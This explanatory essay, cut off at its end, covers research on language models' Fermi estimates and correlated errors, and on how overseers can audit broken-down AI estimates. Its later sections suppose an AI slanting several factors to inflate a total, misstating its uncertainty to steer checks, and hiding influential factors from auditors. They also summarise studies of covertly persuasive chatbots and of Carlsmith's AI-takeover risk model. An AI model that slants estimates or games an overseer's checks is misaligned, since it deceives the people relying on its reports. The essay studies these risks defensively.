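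*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents 928 Fermi questions collected from quizzes, science competitions and websites. One asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The worked answer is 7 days × 18 litres per student per day × 516 students = 65,016 litres. Someone else could reasonably assume a bigger school or start from the number of taps, so an answer only needs to be near the right power of ten.

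### 2.5 million answers to 529 questions

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 models on 529 of these questions. Anyone can download the models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters. Most models answered each question about 350 times, for a total of 2.51 million answers. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of the answers were within a factor of about three of the answer key, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

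The later of two prompts told the models to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, such as population × rate × fraction. But both prompts asked for the final number before the reasoning, and the researchers had switched off the models' separate thinking modes. A model that followed the format therefore wrote its total before any of the factors, so its answer was closer to a holistic estimate with a justification attached than to a real decomposition. Even so, the prompt that asked for factors lowered the average error by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.6, in the six models tested with both prompts.

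### Why thirty answers are worth about one

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high scores +1 and one 100 times too low scores −2. They treated each error as a sum:

error of one answer = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all the questions, c is the additional error on this question, and u is the variation from one answer to the next. A model's answers to the same question share μ and c and differ only in u.

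Suppose a city loses 9 billion litres of water a year, and thirty estimates from one model range from 70 to 120 billion. Their average, about 90 billion, would vary less than a single estimate but would still be ten times too high.

To find out how much of the error is shared in this way, the researchers compared the two variances:

ρ = Var(c) / [Var(c) + Var(u)]

The median across the 15 models was 0.906, so about 91% of the variance came from the part that a model repeats every time. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent answers. For N = 30:

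N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.27 = 1.10

Asking more times wouldn't help, because the formula's value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.10. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7% compared with a single answer in the median model, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had scattered around the truth instead of around a wrong figure, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

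Apart from the error they shared, the answers varied almost independently of each other. Making the models more random didn't help much. In a test on four models, a higher randomness setting made the answers spread out about four times as much but changed the error of a ten-answer average by at most about 1%.

The value of ρ depends on the questions, and the Fermi questions covered an extreme range, with true values from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, ρ was 0.76, and one model, gpt-oss-20b, cut its error by 22% by averaging its answers. Repeated answers are more useful when a model is unsure and its answers vary widely than when it is consistently wrong.

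### A pull towards the millions

All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate those above a billion, as researchers have suspected people do. The typical model's trend switched from overestimating to underestimating at about two million. At the median slope, a model would underestimate a quantity of 20 billion by a factor of about 30.

Hedging towards the middle is sensible for an estimator who doesn't know the answer, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. An overseer can't correct it by scaling up every large estimate, because the models' largest answers tended to be too large, even though the models underestimated the largest quantities. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted the best straight-line correction from estimates to true values, it pulled the estimates even further towards the middle.

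The pull explains only about 17% of the shared error. Most of the rest is specific to particular questions.

### Different models miss the same questions

After the researchers removed this pull, the errors of different models on the same question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The errors of models from the same family were hardly more alike than those of models from different families.

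It is unclear why the models share errors. They may have learned from similar text, the questions may mislead everyone in the same way, or the answer key may be wrong. The researchers flagged 29 questions on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of 30 or more. They could check the true value for four of these, and the models were right each time. But dropping all 29 questions reduced the models' shared error by only about 5%.

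Single answers from two different models correlated at 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two answers from one model. The same formula then gives these effective numbers:

| Answers | All from one model | Each from a different model | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 5 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.65 | 30 |

Asking a second model therefore adds about a quarter as much information as an independent answer would, and asking the first model again adds about a twentieth as much. The formula slightly overstates both figures because it ignores any overall tendency the models share to estimate too high or too low.

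Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than using teams of copies of a single one. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. An overseer who can either add a weaker model or switch to a better one should therefore switch.

Larger models also share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. That figure exaggerates the problem, because events can surprise any forecaster. Two forecasters who gave every event a 70% chance would have identical errors even if 70% was the best anyone could do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence because it looked at questions that two models both got wrong. The models often chose the same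 wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by asking another model.

### Debate brought agreement without accuracy

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let teams of five copies of a model compare answers and revise them twice. Unlike the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, these exchanges had no judge and no assigned sides. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies settled on exactly the same number on at least half the questions.

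The error the copies shared barely changed. Averaging and debate together reduced error by 2.1% compared with a single answer, at fifteen times the cost. In a second set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much, while their answers spread further apart. So the discussion produced the agreement, but the small gain in accuracy seems to have come from revising. Because of a software fault, some copies saw a garbled version of a teammate's number, but leaving out the affected teams didn't change the result.

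An overseer who saw only the last round would find several matching estimates and might take them for confirmation.

### When the factors set the total

In one variant of the experiment, the factors did determine the estimate. Five models listed their factors as bare numbers joined by multiplication and division signs, and a calculator worked out the result. The estimates got much worse. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that the models had chosen bad factors, and that a product of several wrong numbers can be further off than one wrong intuition.

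The format may partly explain the weak results. The models had to write the numbers before any explanation, without words or units, so they had little chance to think about what each factor meant. The experiment is a poor guide to how a model would do if it first worked out a sensible breakdown and then estimated each part.

Like Liu and colleagues before them, Fortuna and Bertalanič scored only the totals. They didn't check whether the models agreed on the factors, or whether two models with the same wrong total had made the same mistake. Kalyan and colleagues had made it possible to examine the factors by giving each question a list of supporting facts and a small program that combines them. They also trained models of the time to produce both an answer and such a program. A model's program typically gave a different number from the model's stated answer. But the breakdowns Kalyan and colleagues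 supplied are a weak standard for grading others, because each shows only one way to reach an answer and its facts aren't always accurate.

Other researchers have tested models on the kind of number that often serves as a factor. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The typical error was about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, but about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having the models reason for longer did not consistently improve their estimates. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that somewhat older models' estimates of similar statistics were about as informative as five data points, which for the average weight of a group of patients would mean weighing five of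 them.

Hobor and colleagues also found that the models tended to err in the same direction. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. If a breakdown multiplied two percentages that were each too low by the same ratio, the result would be about a fifth of the true value. A second model with the same bias would probably approve both factors.

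### Ranges that are too narrow

An overseer could ask an AI for a range instead of asking a second AI for an estimate. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with FermiEval, a set of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. They asked small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

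GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked to be 90% sure, and 64% of the time when it was asked to be 99% sure. People's ranges are also too narrow, but an overseer might expect a model to widen its range noticeably when asked to be more certain.

The answer key has at least one mistake. It says that covering Pennsylvania would take 10¹³ pennies. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so covering it in a square grid would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ pennies. This two-factor breakdown is enough to show that the exponent should be at least 14. A model whose range excluded 10¹³ may therefore have been right.

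Newer models also give ranges that are too narrow, though no one seems to have repeated the Fermi experiments on the leading models of late 2026. Hobor and colleagues collected 95% ranges from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others, and these contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models to forecast 1,000 quantities, such as the year's shortfall in the silver supply, with a collection of news articles to search. The models' 90% ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, and 61.5% for the worst. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, but most models fell below 65% when the answer was over 100,000, as cost estimates tend to be.

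An office with a record of past estimates could correct for ranges that are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues worked out how much wider the ranges needed to be on questions with known answers, then widened every range by that amount. The widened ranges contained the true answer about as often as they were supposed to. This correction works only if new questions resemble the old ones, and it doesn't improve the estimates themselves.

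### What a matching answer is worth

Suppose an overseer has 100 estimates from one model, 50 of them sound, and asks a second model to estimate the same quantities. The second model's figures roughly match 45 of the sound estimates. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, the figures might also match 5 of the faulty estimates, so 45 of the 50 matching estimates (90%) would be sound. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the figures might match 30 of the faulty estimates, so only 45 of the 75 matching estimates (60%) would be sound. Agreement is then weaker evidence that an estimate is sound, even though the models agree more often.

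A model's agreement with itself can be even weaker evidence of accuracy than its agreement with another model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. Its most common answer was wrong on about 52% of all questions, and on 48% of those where at least 80% of its answers agreed.

Agreement is more informative when it is among many different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to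 2.2 independent votes.

Choosing a second model from a different family sounds like an obvious precaution, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used detectors that read models' internal activity to see which claims the models took to be true. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, yet both kinds of pair accepted roughly 9% of the false claims together. The chance that both models accept a false claim is

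p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are each model's chance of accepting it, and ρ is now the correlation between the two models' errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, as in one of the comparisons, reduces their joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's own error rate at the original correlation would reduce them to 4.2%.

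Models don't always fail on the same questions, though. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that on each of 130 hard science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. An overseer would still find it hard to tell which model that was.

Disagreement is more useful. If two models' estimates differ by a factor of ten, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more, whatever mistakes they share. A breakdown can then show which factors differ. Suppose one model puts a city's leakage at 6.6 billion litres, using 150 litres per person and a 20% loss, and another puts it at 9.4 billion, using 229 litres and 18.8%. The totals alone could pass for two rough guesses at the same quantity, but the factors show that nearly all of the difference comes from the litres per person. The labels should explain why, because the first figure covers only water used at home and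 the second covers all water put into the pipes.

If both models leave out the shops and factories, their factors will match and comparing them won't reveal the omission. The overseer would then need a figure from outside the models, like the official total that revealed the error in the deworming estimate.

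## Slanted factors and the choice of what to check

A slant is deliberate, unlike most errors that two models share. Someone who checks a slanted estimate one factor at a time may approve every factor.

If an estimate multiplies n factors and the estimator raises each by a share t, the total grows by a factor of

(1 + t)ⁿ

Six factors raised by 20% each give 1.2⁶ = 2.99, which almost triples the total. The more factors there are, the less each has to move:

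| Number of slanted factors | Rise in each that doubles the total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 41% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 10 | 7% |

A long breakdown therefore gives an overseer more to check, but also gives a dishonest estimator more places to hide small changes. Sums are safer in this respect, because raising every item in a budget by 20% raises the total by only 20%, however many items there are.

### Each lookup leaves less room

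Suppose someone has told the AI to make the city's leaks look bad, and it raises three of the factors in the leak estimate by 20%:

720,000 people × 180 litres × 24% × 365 days = 11.35 billion litres

That is 1.73 times the original 6.57 billion. The next table shows the highest total the AI could still reach as a checker looks up more factors, assuming the checker accepts a 20% rise in any factor they haven't looked up.

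| What the checker has looked up | Highest total, billion litres | Compared with the original line |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.35 | 1.73 times |
| Population | 9.46 | 1.44 times |
| Population, and the range of company figures for the other two | 7.88 | 1.20 times |
| Population, the local leakage rate (20%), and the range for household use | 7.01 | 1.07 times |

The third row shows that a lookup can help even if it doesn't give the exact value. No company in England has a leakage rate of 24% or household use of 180 litres per person, so the published ranges alone rule out more than half of the remaining slant.

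An AI that slants its estimate carefully would leave the population figure alone, because a census would expose the change, and would slant only factors that are hard to look up. Checking the easy factors doesn't remove that slant, but it limits where the slant can be. It doesn't help with slant that comes from leaving out a factor or from the choice of steps.

### Errors that all lean one way

An overseer can also check whether the errors lean one way by writing down their own best value for each factor before seeing the AI's, then noting whether each difference pushes the total up or down. (If the estimate divides by a factor, a value that is too low pushes the total up.) Honest, independent errors in six factors would all push the total the same way in only one of 32 estimates. With three factors, this would happen in one of four, which is too often to be much evidence of slant.

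Auditors therefore need to pool short breakdowns. If an AI makes ten estimates with three factors each, and 24 of the 30 differences push the total up, chance alone would produce at least that many upward differences about once in 1,400 tries. The real probability is higher, because the errors aren't independent. An AI that has learned too high a leakage rate will repeat it for all ten cities, even if nobody intended a slant.

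Financial auditors have long faced this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Under *AS 2810*, its standard on evaluating audit results, auditors must consider whether management is biased if a company's estimates all differ from the best-supported ones in ways that raise earnings, even if each estimate is reasonable on its own. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a guidance document on estimates, likewise has auditors judge the important assumptions in combination as well as individually.

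*AS 2810* describes two other signs that help separate a slant from an honest mistake. The first is that a company's estimates sit at one end of their reasonable ranges one year and at the other end the next. This suggests a slant because an honest error usually doesn't change when the desired answer does. The second is that managers correct the mistakes that lowered earnings and leave the ones that raised them. An overseer could test an AI for the same selective correction by sending it a list of errors in both directions and seeing which ones it corrects.

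A slant can be too small to notice in a single estimate. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models estimate salaries for real jobs, then changed only the job title. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%, although such jobs paid only about 2.7% more than closely matched ones. Few people would question a salary that is 7% too high, but as the table above shows, multiplying ten factors that are each 7% too high would roughly double the final estimate.

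### Where to spend the checks

An overseer who can't check everything should start with the factors that could move the total most. That depends on how uncertain a factor is and on how strongly the total responds to it. In a pure product, a 10% error in any factor changes the total by about 10%, so only the uncertainty matters. In a sum, an item's size matters too. Here is an invented estimate for replacing old water pipes that has both:

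cost = length × price per kilometre + planning + traffic control

| Part | Estimate | Typical error | Effect on the total | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 km | 2% | £0.6 million | 0.5% |
| Price per km | £300,000 | 25% | £7.5 million | 83% |
| Planning | £3 million | 50% | £1.5 million | 3% |
| Traffic control | £6 million | 50% | £3.0 million | 13% |

The total is £39 million. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by about £8.2 million. The planning cost has twice the percentage error of the price, but knowing the planning cost exactly would only reduce the typical error to £8.1 million. Knowing the price to within 5% would reduce it to £3.7 million.

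The time each check takes also matters. Suppose checking the price takes ten hours and checking the traffic cost takes one. The traffic check then removes more variance per hour, so it is the better choice for someone with only an hour. For someone with ten hours, the price is still the best place to start.

The weak point in this method is the column of typical errors, because if the AI supplies those numbers, it also decides what the overseer checks. An AI that slanted the price could move it near the bottom of the list by giving it a typical error of 2%. Even without any slant, models tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

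### Asking a model what influenced its answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. A checker tests some of these reports by replacing the part in question several times and counting how often the answer changes. If the answer changes in two of three tries, the measured influence is 0.67.

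In the paper's example, a manager must choose between two job candidates. One is a 28-year-old White man who is punctual and has worked in the field for three years. The other is a 35-year-old Black woman who has two more years of experience but arrives five minutes late. Punctuality is a job requirement, and the model picks the man.

| Part of the question | Reported influence | Measured influence | Squared error |
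|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The score is minus the sum of the squared errors for the parts the checker tests. A perfect report would score zero. This one scores −1.00 if the checker tests all five parts.

Each test uses only a few replacements, so an honest report will often miss the measured value by chance. If a part's true influence is Δ, the model reports p, and the checker tries n replacements, the average penalty for a tested part is

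(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ) / n

Honesty makes the first term zero. The model can change the second term only by avoiding the test. If the checker chooses which parts to test without looking at the report, the model can't avoid the test, so honesty gives it the best average score.

### Why silence pays

Zhang and colleagues show that testing mostly the parts that the model calls important gives it a reason to hide some of them, even though such testing seems sensible when the budget is limited.

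Suppose a question has two parts. Changing the first always changes the answer (Δ = 1), and changing the second changes it half the time (Δ = 0.5). The checker tests one part by trying three replacements, and picks the part with probability proportional to its reported influence. If the model reports the true values, 1 and 0.5, the checker tests the second part a third of the time. When it does, the model's average penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083, purely from noise. If the model instead reports 0 for the second part, the checker always tests the first, and the model gets no penalty because its report for that part is correct.

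The remedy is to set aside a share of the checks and choose those at random, whatever the report says. These are the average scores in the example:

| Report for the second part | All checks follow the report | 10% random | 20% random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| 0 (silent) | 0 | −0.017 | −0.033 | −0.167 |

Random checks barely affect an honest model but penalize a silent one heavily, because they sometimes test the part it hid. Honesty does better than silence here once about 18% of the checks are random. With ten replacements per test, there is less noise to avoid, and 6% is enough. However, under the mixed rule with 20% random checks, a model that shades its report to 0.45 still does slightly better than an honest one. Zhang and colleagues prove only that a large enough random share makes honesty better than complete silence.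 They tested partly distorted reports numerically.

Another possible remedy is to give the model a bonus for each reported part that the checker tests, to encourage complete reports. But this also rewards false reports. If the bonus is 0.25 and the model reports an influence of 0.3 for a part that had none, it loses 0.09 and gains 0.25 when that part is tested. The model gains overall from any false report of influence below 0.5, the square root of the bonus.

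### Tests on five models

Zhang and colleagues measured influences for two DeepSeek and three Qwen models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They then calculated what a purely self-interested agent would report under each rule.

| How the checker chooses | Parts hidden | Parts exaggerated | Parts reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported influence | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
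| The same, with a bonus | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Regardless of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% regardless of the report | – | – | about 98% |

Under the first rule, the agent was apparently truthful only about parts with no influence, and hid every part that mattered. The share it reported truthfully in the first row, 63.1%, is the same as the share it exaggerated in the second, and the exaggerated parts were ones with no influence. Some of the hiding may reflect ties, because a part that always changes the answer involves no noise, so the agent would have lost nothing by reporting it. The pattern held with two other scoring formulas, so it comes from how the checker chooses, not from the squared errors.

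The evidence that real models behave this way is weaker. When the researchers showed models a menu of reports with the expected reward beside each, the models nearly always chose silence under the first rule and honesty under the random one. But the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mostly tested whether they could find the largest number in a table. When the models had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices moved in the predicted direction.

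Models also misreport how important each part is even when nothing rewards it. When they were simply asked to rate each part's importance, their average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.965 on school arithmetic, 0.783 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, 0.709 on questions about social bias, and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions that need common sense.

In one of the bias questions, Helen did badly on the maths part of an engineering interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and gave gender an influence of zero, yet its answer changed when the checker changed the genders. This may not reflect prejudice, since swapping the two people's identities may also have swapped who did well. But a checker who tested only the factors the model rated as important would have missed that the answer changed.

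### From reported influences to factors

These experiments concern what influenced an answer, while an overseer of estimates usually wants to know whether the factors are right. In a multiplied estimate, the AI can't misstate how much each factor matters to the total, because the formula shows it. But the AI can misstate how sure it is of a factor or how good its source is. If the overseer uses those statements to decide what to check, the AI has much the same incentive to misstate them, because calling a factor well established keeps the overseer from examining it.

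The incentive to hide factors depends on checks penalizing even an honest AI. Looking up a population is a fairly reliable check, but human checkers raise false alarms, and an AI trained to avoid objections would learn to hide its factors. An AI that isn't trained or rewarded on the results of checks has no such reason to hide anything, though it may still be wrong about which of its factors are weak.

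So the case for some random checks also applies here, but the 10% figure doesn't, because the right share depends on how noisy the checks are and how much the AI has to gain. Suppose an overseer can check three factors out of ten in each estimate. They could choose two by uncertainty and influence and draw the third at random from the other eight. If the AI slants the same low-ranked factor every time, the random check has a one-in-eight chance of picking it in any one estimate and a 93% chance of picking it at least once in twenty estimates, though the overseer still has to recognise the slant.

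The random draw of which factors to check should come after the AI has committed to them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this order in a scheme for getting honest probabilities from AI agents. It also divides each checked result by the chance of a check, so a report with a 10% chance of being checked counts ten times as much when it is checked. That keeps the average reward the same however rare the checks are. For audits of AI research, Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some of the work at random because random samples show whether failures are becoming more common.

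A random draw from the AI's list can't pick a factor that isn't on it. The businesses missing from the leak estimate could never be checked, but Zhang and colleagues' proof requires every part to have a chance of being checked. The overseer would need to draw from a list written by someone other than the AI.

### Do people notice slanted AI advice?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can find deliberately slanted factors in an AI's estimate. The closest studies of ordinary users are about advice, and the participants did badly.

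*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote those books. Only 22.3% of that chatbot's users reported noticing any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also told to hide its aim. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books didn't significantly reduce the effect.

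Choosing a book is a matter of taste, but Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a right answer. People chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share of correct choices by 29.3 percentage points, and telling people that their bank provided the chatbot and had a financial interest made no clear difference. A short decomposition would have settled the question. If x is the amount paid in each time, the final value is proportional to

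(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

With £100 payments, a fund that charges £1 per purchase and 10% at the end leaves the investor £99 × 0.90 = £89.10 per payment, while one that charges £4 and 6% leaves £96 × 0.94 = £90.24. Anyone who did both calculations could have compared the funds without relying on the chatbot.

More specific warnings may help more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from chatbots with harmful hidden aims. An interface that marked the manipulative passages and explained the aim they might serve reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how often such warnings would make people reject honest advice.

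### Reviewers who passed both sides

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) came closest to testing slanted estimates. The researchers gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report.

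The agents' estimates leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions tested. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each. For 31 of the reports (78%), at least two of the three found no major error. An AI reviewer passed 137 of all 160 reports (86%), and its pass rate didn't differ significantly between the two sides. These figures don't measure how well reviewers can detect a slant, because the reviewers were looking for serious errors of method and nobody had told them to look for a slant. They also saw no reports from agents without an assigned belief. But ordinary review of one analysis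 at a time did let through estimates that pointed in opposite directions.

An agent can produce a slant without having a belief. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a request for "one compelling, defensible finding" was enough. On simulated data with no real effects, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. A single test chosen in advance would produce one about 5% of the time.

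In the immigration study, much of the slant came from what the agents chose to measure. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to find that immigration reduced support for welfare, and those that used new arrivals tended to find the opposite. The agents favoured the measure that suited their side. Both measures are legitimate, so looking up the numbers wouldn't reveal the slant.

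Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with many others that someone could reasonably have produced from the same data. They call their measure the m-value:

m = 2 × the share of acceptable analyses at least as extreme, in the same direction, as the reported one

They built a comparison set of 4,392 analyses for about $100 and used it to check the human teams' results. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

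An overseer could do something similar with a broken-down estimate by having AIs with different starting views write 200 breakdowns of the same quantity. If only three of them reach a total at least as high as the estimate under review, that estimate's m-value is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. The overseer can then compare its factors with those of more typical breakdowns to see which choices made its total so high. But the 200 breakdowns would contain any errors the models share, and an estimate that was unusual because it avoided those errors would also get a low m-value.

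## How the choice of steps moves a probability: Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

Many of the numbers an overseer most wants to check are probabilities, which people often estimate by breaking an event into steps that must all happen. The choice of steps can raise or lower the estimate even when nobody intends to bias it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. He wrote that he mainly hoped to make disagreements more productive, not to promote a particular number.

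Each of the six premises has a conditional probability, which is the chance that it is true if all the earlier ones are.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
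| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some AI in use seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

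Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. He also called the numbers unstable. Low probabilities for every premise gave an overall estimate of about 1%, and high ones gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives only the new overall figure, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

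Readers who disagree with the probability given to one premise can replace it. Someone who is now almost certain that such AI will exist well before 2070 could change the 65% to 100%, which raises the overall estimate to 7.9%. But the other five probabilities may then need to change too. If the AI arrives early, people have less time to learn how to make it safe, so the third premise becomes more likely.

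### The same total for opposite reasons

Twelve people reviewed the report, and most gave their own number for every premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment later had superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do the same, under a $231,000 contract from Open Philanthropy. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. Their row in the table below gives the group's medians from May 2023. All figures are percentages.

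| | 1. AI feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Overall estimate given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 1.7 | 2 |
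| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%, but they disagreed about almost every step behind that figure. Wallace doubted that the AI would exist by 2070, but thought that if it did, and the other earlier premises held, it would very probably do great damage. The engineer was confident that the AI would exist, but expected people to respond to early warnings before the damage reached a trillion dollars. A reader who saw only the two totals would have thought they agreed.

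The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They were much more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. So they expected AI to be hard to make safe, but thought people would probably contain it. They gave only 40% to the last premise, which is partly a moral question about whether a future without human control would be bad. More evidence about AI might not settle that part of the disagreement.

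The breakdown also shows which premises contribute most to a disagreement. Carlsmith's total is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for both the third and fifth premises, Thorstad's total would have been 0.7%, so those two premises are the best place to start resolving their disagreement. Kokotajlo's total is 8.5 times Carlsmith's, and the same two premises account for a factor of 4.5.

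### Direct estimates came out higher

Most reviewers' overall estimates match the product of their numbers, so they don't show what the reviewers would have said without the breakdown. There are a few exceptions. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, and one of his objections was that multiplying many stages gives answers that are too low. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers came to only 0.4%, and said he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent.

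The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for the six steps. Part of that gap could be a statistical artefact, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. The superforecasters also answered four questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In two of them, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the six-step product, though it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe.

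In all these cases, the six-step product is lower than the other estimate. There are only a few cases, and nobody knows the true probability, so we can't say which estimates are closer to it. Researchers could compare both methods with known answers in the experiments on estimating quantities, but Carlsmith's question has no known answer yet.

### Trump's six stages

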